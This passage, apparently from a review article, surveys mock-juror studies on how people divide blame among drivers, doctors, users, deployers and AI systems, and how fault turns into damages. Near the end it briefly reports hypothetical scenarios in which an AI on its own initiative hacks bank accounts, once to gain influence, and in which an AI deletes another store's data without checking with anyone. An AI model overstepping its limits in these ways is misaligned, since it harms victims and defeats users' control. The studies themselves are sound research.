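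On a slider from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser), the average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a human (d = 0.41). Participants divided fault almost equally between two humans, but put more of it on the judge when the advice came from a machine. The judge had done exactly the same thing in both versions. (Doctors who accept an AI's advice are in a similar position, and mock jurors have judged them too.)

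Avery's explanation is that people look for someone capable of moral wrongdoing. Participants rated whether each party had the moral capacity needed for the task, giving the judge 63 out of 100, the human expert 50 and the AI 18. Parties with higher scores also received more fault, but the reported p-value implies that moral capacity accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in fault. Participants also rated moral capacity after assigning fault, so some may have chosen a rating that justified their earlier answer.

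### Can jurors learn to allow for the handoff?

Avery then gave the AI version of the bail story to 80 new participants. Half of them also read a summary of research showing that handoffs put the person who takes over at a disadvantage. That half averaged 49.4, almost an equal split, while those who read only the story averaged 38.3.

If that held up in court, an expert witness on human attention could greatly help a driver, or a plaintiff seeking to hold the manufacturer responsible. But each group had only 40 people, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The summary was also one-sided, since it told participants that handoffs set people up to fail. In a trial, the company could call its own expert to say that the driver had been trained and warned. Answers varied more among participants who read the summary, and Avery suggests that it may have made some of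 them harsher toward the judge.

TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes an experiment by Niek Beckers and colleagues in which participants recognized that automation had made drivers less able to avoid a crash, but still blamed the driver most. The researchers call this a "culpability gap". The result suggests that jurors may accept everything an expert says about attention and still think that the driver should have been watching.

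A judge who receives a bail recommendation can take time to question it, while a driver may have only a few seconds to take over. Avery tested the summary only on the bail story, so it might work better or worse for a crash.

### When only the automation fails

Peng Liu and Du reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2021. As the Society for Risk Analysis's *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* explains, their participants judged hypothetical crashes of semi-autonomous cars. When the automation caused a crash, participants assigned more blame and responsibility to it and its manufacturer than to a human driver who caused one. They also judged the automation's crash to be more severe and less acceptable, whether the victim was injured or killed, and thought the victim should receive more compensation.

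These findings are consistent with the result for crashes in which both drivers made mistakes, because Liu and Du compared two crashes that each had a single culprit, so the supervising human had done nothing to draw blame away from the machine. They conflict with the results from Awad and Levine's stories about one mistake, in which it made no reliable difference to blame whether a human or a machine was responsible. One possible explanation is that the guilty driver in those stories swerved into a pedestrian for no reason. Blame averaged around 80 out of 100 for both human and machine drivers, which left little room for a difference to appear.

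Liu and Du attribute the harsher judgments to emotion, because crashes caused by automation made people feel more negative. In an earlier field experiment by Liu's team, 300 people rode in a semi-autonomous car, and their trust rose while their negative feelings declined. If emotion does explain the harsher judgments, jurors who have ridden in such cars should judge less harshly, though the field experiment did not measure blame.

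The other studies don't capture how the finding about compensation could affect trials. A jury that put half the fault on a driver might still award the victim more because software was involved. The company could then pay as much for its reduced share as it would have paid for a larger share of a smaller award.

### Users with nothing to supervise

Fully driverless cars have no human supervisor, but Zhai and colleagues found that people still hold the user more responsible for harm than they would a taxi passenger. Their seven experiments, with 2,668 people in total, covered owners of private driverless cars and robotaxi passengers. A pedestrian suffered the same injuries in every case, and none of the users could control the car.

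The result was similar among Chinese and South Korean participants. It was also similar when participants imagined being the user themselves, and even when the user was not in the car. This is a broader effect than Elish's crumple zone, which involves an operator who had at least a small part in the failure. Zhai and colleagues compared users with other users, however, so their results do not show that people would hold a robotaxi passenger more responsible than the robotaxi company. (Fault can also move to the users of generative AI, as a later section explains.)

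### Sharing a job with an AI

Most of this research is about cars, but *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) is about office work. It reports four experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank. One member was always human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human. In the story, an internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but nothing indicated which member was responsible.

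Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two. In some versions they imagined being the first team member, and in others they judged someone else. The table shows the first member's average share.

| Mistake | First team member | Paired with an AI | Paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (experiment 1) | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified financial information | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
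| Filing error | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans that customers couldn't repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination (experiment 4) | An employee called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discrimination (experiment 4) | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human's share was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI partner in every comparison, and the effect was about the same for a serious mistake as for a filing error. People took on more responsibility themselves, which is striking because they usually prefer to blame someone else. But in the first experiment, they gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility.

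Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they assume the human had more freedom to act differently. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44 percent of the effect. In the fourth, the researchers asked participants how much of a mind the teammate had, including whether it could tell right from wrong. Participants saw much less of a mind in the AI, but this did not explain why they held the human more responsible.

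This counts against Avery's explanation, because telling right from wrong is close to what Avery meant by moral capacity. But participants rated autonomy on sliders that compared the two team members, much like the sliders for responsibility, while they rated mind on a seven-point scale that covered only the teammate. Similar questions tend to produce similar answers, so the shared format could have made autonomy look more important than it was. Measuring autonomy and mind the same way in the same experiment would make the comparison fairer.

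### Where the designs part ways

The most important difference between these experiments is who made the mistake. Participants blamed the human more than the machine when both had failed or when the story left the cause open, but blamed the machine more when it had clearly failed alone.

| Study | Who made the mistake | Party rated on the machine's side | More blame or responsibility for |
|---|---|---|---|
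| Awad and Levine, one mistake | Secondary driver | Car or company | Whoever made the mistake |
| Awad and Levine, two mistakes | Both drivers | Car or company | Human |
| Avery, crashes | Often unclear, with the human driving at impact | AI, developers or company | Human |
| Avery, bail | AI adviser and judge | AI | Human |
| Liu and Du | Automation in one crash, driver in the other | Automation and manufacturer | Automation and manufacturer |
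| Nyilasy and colleagues | Unknown | AI | Human |

Having the last chance to act seems to affect blame less than one might expect. Awad and Levine gave that chance, the secondary driver's role, to the human for some participants and to the machine for others. When both had made mistakes, being the secondary driver changed blame by between −7 and +2 points across the five experiments. In Avery's crash stories, the human always had control last, so the results cannot separate the effect of having control last from the effect of being human.

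Giving participants the option to blame the company made little difference in Avery's crash stories. It could matter more in the bank experiments, where the slider ran only between the human and the AI. Participants who thought the bank should have tested its software could not record that, and may have chosen the human as the closest option to the bank. Stojilović and colleagues' participants, who could rate the company separately, gave it about twice as much blame when its taxi drove itself. Neither Awad and Levine nor Avery asked the same person to rate the driver, the AI and the company separately, although that would be closer to a jury's task.

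The response scale can also exaggerate the conflict. Suppose a juror thinks a driver deserves 80 points of blame out of 100 and the company 70. Separate scales would show heavy blame for both. On a single slider between the two, the same juror would choose a point slightly on the driver's side of the middle, and so would a juror who gave the driver 20 and the company 10. Avery's averages show which party participants blamed more, but not how much they blamed the company.

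It is harder to tell whether nationality matters. Awad and Levine and Avery studied Americans, while Liu's team works in China and also used a different design. Chinese and South Korean participants agreed with each other in Zhai and colleagues' experiments, but that is little evidence of how either group compares with Americans.

In Awad and Levine's second experiment, a machine received 16 fewer points of blame when a human supervisor had also failed than when it was driving alone. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to look for any mistake by the person at the wheel, such as streaming a television show on a phone. The plaintiff's lawyer would do better to show that the company chose a design that depended on that person never looking away.

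## How do mock jurors judge doctors who followed or overruled an AI?

Mock-juror research on automated decisions is most developed in medicine, largely because the defendant is a person. If a patient is harmed after a doctor uses a diagnostic program, the patient can sue the doctor for malpractice (professional negligence), and jurors have a familiar standard to apply. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, defines the standard of care as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances.

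The AI's advice becomes evidence of what a reasonable doctor would have done. Each side normally calls medical experts, who testify long after the event, whereas the AI's output dates from the moment of the decision. The patient's lawyer can ask why the doctor ignored a correct warning, and the doctor's lawyer can argue that a problem the AI also missed was hard to see. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. A doctor who does use it may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one.

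### Following the AI and giving standard care

In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that doctors who followed an AI's unorthodox advice would increase their risk of liability, because the law favors standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this claim on potential jurors in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), using scenarios that Price, Gerke and Cohen had written.

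In March 2020, about 2,000 US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved program, Oncology-AI, to recommend chemotherapy doses. Depending on the version they read, the program recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or five times that, 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

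Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans, and reported the results in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). Germany has a civil-law system without lay juries, and its courts rely heavily on independent medical experts whom they appoint.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Treatment given | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
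|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Unorthodox dose, accepted | Unorthodox | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unorthodox dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Unorthodox | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

Two factors, following the AI and giving standard care, account for the 2020 ratings. On average, the first raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points and the second by 0.68. When the AI recommended five times the usual dose, a doctor who gave the standard dose instead was therefore rated 0.54 points lower than one who followed the advice. This is close to the opposite of what Price, Gerke and Cohen had predicted.

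Tobia and colleagues considered whether the averages might combine two groups, one that cared only about the AI and one that cared only about standard care. Most participants seem to have weighed both. The ratings did not form two clusters, and 77 percent of participants rated both considerations at or above the midpoint of the importance scale.

Both effects were much smaller in the 2023 American sample, at 0.42 points for following the AI and 0.29 for standard care. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the gap between accepting and rejecting it fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Tacconelli and colleagues present this as a successful replication. The direction held, but an effect almost two thirds smaller is a weaker basis for legal advice. When the AI recommended an unorthodox dose, accepting or rejecting it no longer made a significant difference.

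Americans may have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. Both studies excluded many people for failing comprehension or attention checks. The first excluded about a third of its participants, and the second lost nearly half of its Americans, including those who did not finish. In the first study, 761 people remained in the groups whose doctor accepted the advice but only 595 in the groups whose doctor rejected it, so the stories about rejection were probably harder to follow. Including everyone did not change the pattern, though.

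The German participants gave slightly more weight to standard care (0.33 points) than to following the AI (0.19 points). A separate sample of 248 German physicians also judged a doctor more favorably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it.

The treatment failed in every scenario, which makes overruling the AI look worse than it might otherwise. Doctors who accepted the AI's advice made the same mistake it did, but those who overruled it had rejected advice that later proved correct. Participants may have been reacting to that rejection, where hindsight bias would be strongest. The results also offer little support for algorithm aversion, since the two highest American ratings went to doctors who had followed an AI's bad advice.

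These findings are compatible with Avery's bail experiment, in which participants put more fault on a judge who followed an AI than on one who followed a human expert. Tobia and colleagues instead compared following an AI with overruling it. People could blame a doctor less for following an AI than for overruling it, but still more than for following a senior colleague. Neither chemotherapy experiment included a doctor without an AI, so they cannot show whether using an AI makes liability more likely.

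### When a radiologist misses what the AI found

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues included that comparison in a 2025 study in NEJM AI. Their mock jurors read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing an abnormality. For 652 participants, the abnormality was bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. For the other 682, it was cancer on a chest image, and missing it delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. Participants answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

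Each participant read one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality as well or found it, with or without information about how often the AI was wrong. The table gives the percentages from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| Version | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, cancer |
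|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors sided with the plaintiff more often when the AI had found the abnormality the radiologist missed. Compared with no AI, the share rose by almost 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case (p = 0.01) and by 13.5 in the cancer case. When the AI missed the abnormality too, the share fell by 6 points in the brain-bleed case, but that drop could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so a hospital that introduces an AI could expose its radiologists to harsher judgments without changing how well they read scans.

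Information about error rates helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. When the AI had found the bleed, some participants learned that its false discovery rate was 50 percent, meaning that half of the scans it flagged were normal. The share siding with the plaintiff fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent, which was not significantly different from the result without AI. The equivalent drop in the cancer case was under 6 points, which chance could easily produce with about 136 people in each group, so lawyers can't assume that error rates will help every defendant.

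Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think "AI is magic" and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That explanation fits the version in which the AI found the bleed, but it fits less well when the AI missed the bleed and participants learned that its false omission rate was only 1 percent, meaning that 1 in 100 of the scans it called normal contained an abnormality. That figure makes the AI sound very reliable, so jurors may have reasoned that if it missed the bleed, a careful human could have missed it too. Telling some participants that the rate was 1 percent and others that it was 20 percent would help to separate these explanations.

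Neither rate is easy to interpret. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 scans show bleeding, and the AI flags 400 scans, of which 200 show bleeding. Its false discovery rate is 50 percent. It misses the other 100 bleeds, a third of the total, but because it calls 9,600 scans normal, its false omission rate is only about 1 percent. A lawyer could therefore make the same AI seem unreliable by citing the first rate or almost perfect by citing the second, whichever helps the client.

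The 50 percent rate is also a weaker defense than participants seem to have thought. It means that half of the flagged scans do show bleeding, and the patient was about to receive a drug that could make bleeding worse. A juror who realized this might expect a careful radiologist to take the warning very seriously.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

In March 2026 the same research group published another experiment in *Nature Health*, about how the radiologist used the AI. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. A CT scan was supposed to rule out bleeding before the patient received t-PA, a blood thinner. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage.

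In the single-read version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the double-read version, the radiologist interpreted the scan first without the AI and then again with its result. The conclusion was wrong both times. Participants read a short instruction on the standard of care, which AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) quotes.

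The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (about 75 percent) sided with the plaintiff after a single read, compared with 74 of 140 (about 53 percent) after a double read. The difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0002), but because the sample is small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points. The single-read result is close to the 72.9 percent in the earlier experiment, which makes it more credible that jurors blame radiologists more for overruling a correct AI. Carey notes in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that the double-read result is also close to the earlier figure without AI (56.3 percent). Those two figures come from different experiments, so they are only a rough indication that a double read removes all of the added blame.

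It isn't clear why the double read helped. The radiologist overruled the AI in both versions, so participants were not punishing anyone for blindly accepting its answer. They may have given the radiologist credit for the extra effort, or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. A version in which the radiologist looked twice, both times after seeing the AI's result, would help show which matters. The experiment did not cover cases in which the AI misses the abnormality.

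Double reading takes time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein calls this a trade-off that each practice has to settle for itself. Carey interviewed the chief medical officer of Virtual Radiologic, where AI checks scans only after the radiologist has signed the report. If the AI disagrees with the report, another radiologist reviews the case and can send it back for a second look, but the original radiologist decides whether to change the report. Most scans therefore need only one human reading. If mock jurors care mainly about an independent first opinion, this arrangement should protect radiologists about as well as double reading.

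### From a rating to a verdict

Most malpractice cases settle, and a judge can end others before a jury decides them. If nobody can reasonably dispute that the doctor followed the standard of care, the judge can rule for the doctor. The doctor who rejected Oncology-AI's fivefold dose and gave the normal one would have a good chance of such a ruling, so the poor rating participants gave that doctor in 2020 might never matter. The law also protects doctors who follow a practice that a respectable minority of the profession accepts.

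This objection is weaker for the radiology cases. The chemotherapy scenarios stated the standard dose, but there is no comparable standard for how closely a radiologist should read a scan. Experts can disagree about whether a careful radiologist would have seen the bleeding, so a judge is more likely to leave that question to the jury.

In a real trial, jurors would also hear competing experts and discuss the case with each other, neither of which happened in these experiments. Discussion could make the differences larger. If a court drew 12 jurors at random from people who answer as the Nature Health participants did, a majority would initially side with the plaintiff about 95 percent of the time after a single read, but only about 47 percent of the time after a double read. If the initial majority usually persuades the rest, a 22-point gap between individuals would grow to nearly 50 points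 between juries. Strong expert testimony could instead outweigh the effect of the AI.

*Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006) describes sending 1,000 jury-eligible adults a DVD with one of eight versions of a realistic malpractice trial. In some versions, the doctor had used a simple scoring aid to make the diagnosis. Researchers could run more realistic experiments on AI by filming a similar trial about a radiologist who used one and having groups of participants deliberate afterward.

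The findings may not carry over to other fields either. Patients often cannot follow a doctor's reasoning, so they may find it easy to trust a program they don't understand. Most jurors drive, however, and have their own ideas about what a careful driver does, so they may be less willing to excuse a driver for deferring to a car's software.

### The incentive to agree with the AI

Doctors and hospitals can respond to what they expect a jury to do, even if a case never reaches one. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird warns that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, because a patient's lawyer will use the disagreement against them if they are wrong. Patients then undergo extra scans and tests, which raises healthcare costs for everyone.

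If a radiologist disagrees with an AI about 100 flagged scans and is right about 95, overruling the AI spares 95 patients unnecessary follow-up, but the other five could sue, with the AI's correct warnings as evidence. Ordering follow-up for all 100 would avoid those five lawsuits, and the 95 healthy patients would be unlikely to sue over an extra scan. Radiologists had reasons to be overcautious before AI, but a recorded warning makes it riskier to trust their own judgment.

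The incentive is different when the AI calls a scan normal. In the NEJM AI experiment, mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality no more harshly when the AI had missed it too. Jurors who think this way give radiologists no extra incentive to look for what the AI might have missed, so deferring to the AI could be more dangerous here than when it flags an abnormality.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) measured how much radiologists are misled by incorrect AI results. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, first without AI and then with results that they believed came from real programs. The researchers had made 12 of these results wrong, with eight false alarms and four missed cancers. In some sessions they told the radiologists that the patient's file would include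 the AI's result, and in one that it would not.

| Radiologists' errors on images the AI got wrong | No AI | AI result not saved | AI result saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer that the AI missed | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Ordered follow-up after a false alarm | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

(In a further session, which also saved the AI's results, the program drew a box around each suspicious area. Radiologists then missed 20.7 percent of the cancers that the AI had missed.)

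Radiologists were significantly more likely to go along with a false alarm when the AI's result would be saved, which fits a worry about leaving a record of disagreement. But false alarms raised their error rate by about 35 percentage points when the result was saved and by 29 when it wasn't, so most of the deference seems to come from trust in the AI rather than fear of a lawsuit. The study may understate the effect of legal risk, because nobody in it could be sued. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because the study included only five radiologists and 12 wrong results.

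*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with physicians about AI that explains its recommendations. All of them worried that relying on an AI without thinking critically could amount to negligence, and one also worried about how a written record of accepting or rejecting its advice might affect their liability. The American mock jurors in the chemotherapy experiments were more forgiving of doctors who followed an AI than these physicians might expect.

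*Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that doctors write down why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, giving a reason other than the AI's recommendation. Such a note could help a radiologist who overruled the AI after careful thought, but it would also give the patient's lawyer proof that the radiologist had seen the warning. The review also cites a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, had received its first claims identifying AI as a possible factor.

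Making doctors more accountable may not make them better at judging an AI's advice. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 licensed physicians diagnosed ten written cases, first alone and then with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors told beforehand that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 59.2 percent in a control group. Those told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were right 49.6 percent of the time, but this drop was not statistically significant.

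Doctors who were reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI scored 71.7 percent, significantly better than the control group. Agreeing with the AI more often does not seem to explain this, because the shared-responsibility group also agreed with it more and did no better. Each group had only 24 doctors, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and Liu and Wu warn that doctors might start to ignore such reminders over time.

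## Where does the blame go when the law cannot hold the AI itself at fault?

A jury can find a driver or a doctor at fault, but not an AI system. An AI is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay damages. Many people blame the machine anyway. In a negligence trial, jurors can assign the fault they would have given to the AI only to someone else, such as the company behind it, the person using it or the victim. If they think none of them was careless, they assign no fault and the victim receives nothing.

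### How percentages become money

Suppose an accident involving an AI costs someone $100,000. The jury puts 10 percent of the fault on the victim, 20 percent on the deployer (the company that offers the AI for others to use) and 70 percent on the user, who has no money. The amount the victim receives depends on the state's rules for dividing fault and payment among the parties, known as apportionment.

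Two of these rules deal with the victim's own fault. Comparative negligence, the California rule described earlier, would reduce this victim's award by 10 percent, to $90,000. Under contributory negligence, which Maryland still uses, a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

How much each defendant owes depends on the liability rule. Under proportionate liability, defendants pay only their own share, so the deployer would pay $20,000 and the victim would never receive the user's $70,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $90,000 from either defendant, and in practice would collect it from the deployer.

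| Rule for the victim's fault | Rule for the defendants | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | Proportionate liability | $20,000 |
| Comparative negligence | Joint and several liability | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence | Either | $0 |

Many states have compromise rules with a threshold, so a single percentage point of fault can be worth tens of thousands of dollars. Under a 50 percent bar, a victim with $100,000 in damages can recover $51,000 if 49 percent at fault, but nothing if 50 percent at fault. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with at least 51 percent of the fault.

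### Taking the AI off the list

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on how mock jurors reassign an AI's share of the fault when they can no longer assign it to the AI. Each of the 199 American participants judged two of four invented cases about generative AI. In every case, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the user and the deployer.

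| Case | What happened | Answers giving the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI. A scammer uses one of the recordings to get a ransom from her husband. | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignores the warning on an AI's diet plan, fasts on a friend's advice and ends up in the hospital. | 9.5% |
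| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. The author loses a book deal. | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website, and it deletes the data of a store that shares the server. | 37.1% |

In the first phase, participants learned what counts as legal fault. They answered yes-or-no questions based on the Path Model, such as whether each party could have prevented the harm, and divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In the second phase, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law converts fault into damages and divided the fault once more, while an on-screen calculator showed what each defendant might owe.

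About 36 percent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case, mostly in the two cases where it had clearly contributed to the harm, so they weren't blaming it merely for being involved. One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the store's data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35 percent but pointed out that it could only delete files if the deployer's settings allowed it. If jurors can't assign fault to the AI, the deployer is the obvious party for the second participant to blame instead, but the first participant has no obvious alternative.

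People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day assigned the AI only slightly more fault, and the correlations (0.11 and 0.12) were not statistically significant. This is consistent with the experiments in which human-like descriptions raised blame, because those experiments varied the machine rather than comparing people. Two thirds of Nguyen's participants also gave AI the lowest possible score for feeling pain and pleasure, so those scores varied too little to show much correlation with anything.

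### Two measures of blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for when the AI's fault shifts to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. By their absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had assigned the AI some fault (73 percent). It shifted to the user alone in 31 of them, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By their proportional measure, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 answers (27 percent).

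Three participants who judged the leaked manuscript case show why. All of them first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The table shows how each divided the fault when they could no longer assign any to the AI, and what the author would receive under comparative negligence.

| Participant's second answer | Victim / deployer / user | Both defendants can pay | User has no money, proportionate liability |
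|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer absorbs the AI's share | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Victim and user take more than that | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The absolute measure uses the first row as its baseline, in which all 15 points go to the deployer. The second participant gave the deployer only 7 of them, so 8 points leaked. The proportional measure uses the second row as its baseline. The three remaining shares add up to 85, and dividing each by 0.85 brings the total back to 100, with shares of about 12, 47 and 41. By this measure, nothing leaked from the second participant's answer. The third participant's answer shows leakage by both measures, because the deployer's share fell from 40 to 30 despite the 15 extra points to hand out.

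A participant who scales up the other shares will usually count as leaking by the absolute measure, unless the victim and user had little fault to begin with. The 73 percent therefore includes people who may only have been making the numbers add up. The 27 percent is better evidence that some people actively move blame toward the user or the victim. But scaling still costs the victim money. If the user had no money, the author would get $8,000 less from the second participant than from the first.

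Each measure also depends on an assumption about who should bear the AI's fault. The absolute measure makes sense if the deployer should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 percent was enough to make the employer jointly and severally liable.

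The proportional measure instead treats the AI like a bankrupt or absent wrongdoer with no closer connection to the deployer than to anyone else. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court divided a missing party's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their own shares, so that 10 and 40 percent became 20 and 80 percent.

The comparison with an employee seems closer, since the deployer chose how the AI would behave and earns money from it, while the manuscript's author had nothing to do with it. But it isn't always right for the deployer to take on all of the AI's share of the blame. In the data-loss case, the restaurant owner never told the AI that someone else's files were on the server, so some of what a juror first called the AI's fault might have been the user's.

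It is also unclear how much of the 27 percent came from removing the AI. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some participants might have changed their answers anyway. Listing the AI as a party may also have encouraged people to blame it.

With 95 answers, the true rate of proportional leakage could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 37 percent. The participants were experienced online survey takers with at least a bachelor's degree, and they decided alone after reading a paragraph about each case. In a jury room, someone might ask why the victim should take on the machine's share of the blame, or persuade everyone else that the user should.

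### Do jurors adjust fault to change the payout?

In the third phase, about two thirds of participants learned a rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence or the 50 percent bar. Nguyen and colleagues expected some of them to change their findings to get the victim more money, but this was rare. Participants crossed the relevant threshold in 10 of 258 answers (3.9 percent), nine times in the victim's favor. In the comparison group, which learned only comparative negligence and proportionate liability, 3 of 131 answers (2.3 percent) crossed it.

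No single rule had a significant effect, but taken together, the four rules raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 7.6.

A few of the changes look deliberate. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10 percent to exactly 51, the point at which the deployer might have to pay the user's part too. Another lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49, just enough to preserve the claim. None of those who explained why they crossed a threshold mentioned the money. Several gave a new argument about the facts, and the participant who chose 51 percent relied on an assurance about data safety that was not in the case.

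The experiment may underestimate how often real jurors would do this. Participants saw reminders of their earlier answers, which encourages consistency, whereas jurors normally set percentages only once. Participants also did not know whether either defendant could afford to pay, and joint and several liability matters most when one of them can't. For contributory negligence, only 23 percent of the earlier answers put the victim's fault between 1 and 20 percent, where a sympathetic juror could most easily round down to zero.

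Nguyen and colleagues also cite Eli Best and John Donohue's 2012 study of real verdicts. Juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where that would end the claim than in states where it would only reduce the award. The states may differ in other ways, but the study suggests that some jurors take the payout into account.

### Misuse and misalignment

Leakage matters more when people put a lot of blame on the AI, and that depends on who chose the harmful act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. One experiment had three versions, each with just over 50 people. In the misuse version, the user ordered the AI to make money by hacking. The other two versions were about misalignment,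 in which an AI does something its user did not intend. In the first of these, the user asked only for money and the AI decided to hack. In the second, the AI itself decided to seek money as a way of gaining influence. Participants rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100.

| Version | User as cause | AI as cause | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
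| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

In the misuse version, the victim can sue the person who received the most blame. Under misalignment, participants blamed the AI most, so there is much more blame to reassign. Participants gave the user a blame rating of about 50 even when the AI had chosen everything, which suggests that a user could easily become a moral crumple zone.

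Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI ordered a human to hack the accounts, the human's blame was about 87 and the AI's about 57. That was about 40 points more blame for the human than an AI got for following the same order from a human. The researchers think this is because people see an AI as less free to refuse. When the AI told the human only to make money and the human chose to hack, the human's blame rose to about 94 and the AI's fell to about 25.

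In the fourth experiment, participants also rated the AI's developer. In the misuse version, the developer had released the AI despite tests showing that it could attack banks. In the misalignment version, the developer had skipped those tests, and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions (about 78 and 82 out of 100). Although participants rated each party separately, adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, especially in the misalignment version, but barely changed the AI's.

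A user's lawyer may want jurors to hear about the developer's choices, even if the developer is not a defendant. Describing the AI as several components might also help the user. In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame rating under misalignment was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. But all five experiments used variations of one story about stolen money, and participants rated cause and moral blame rather than legal fault.

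### Who people think should pay

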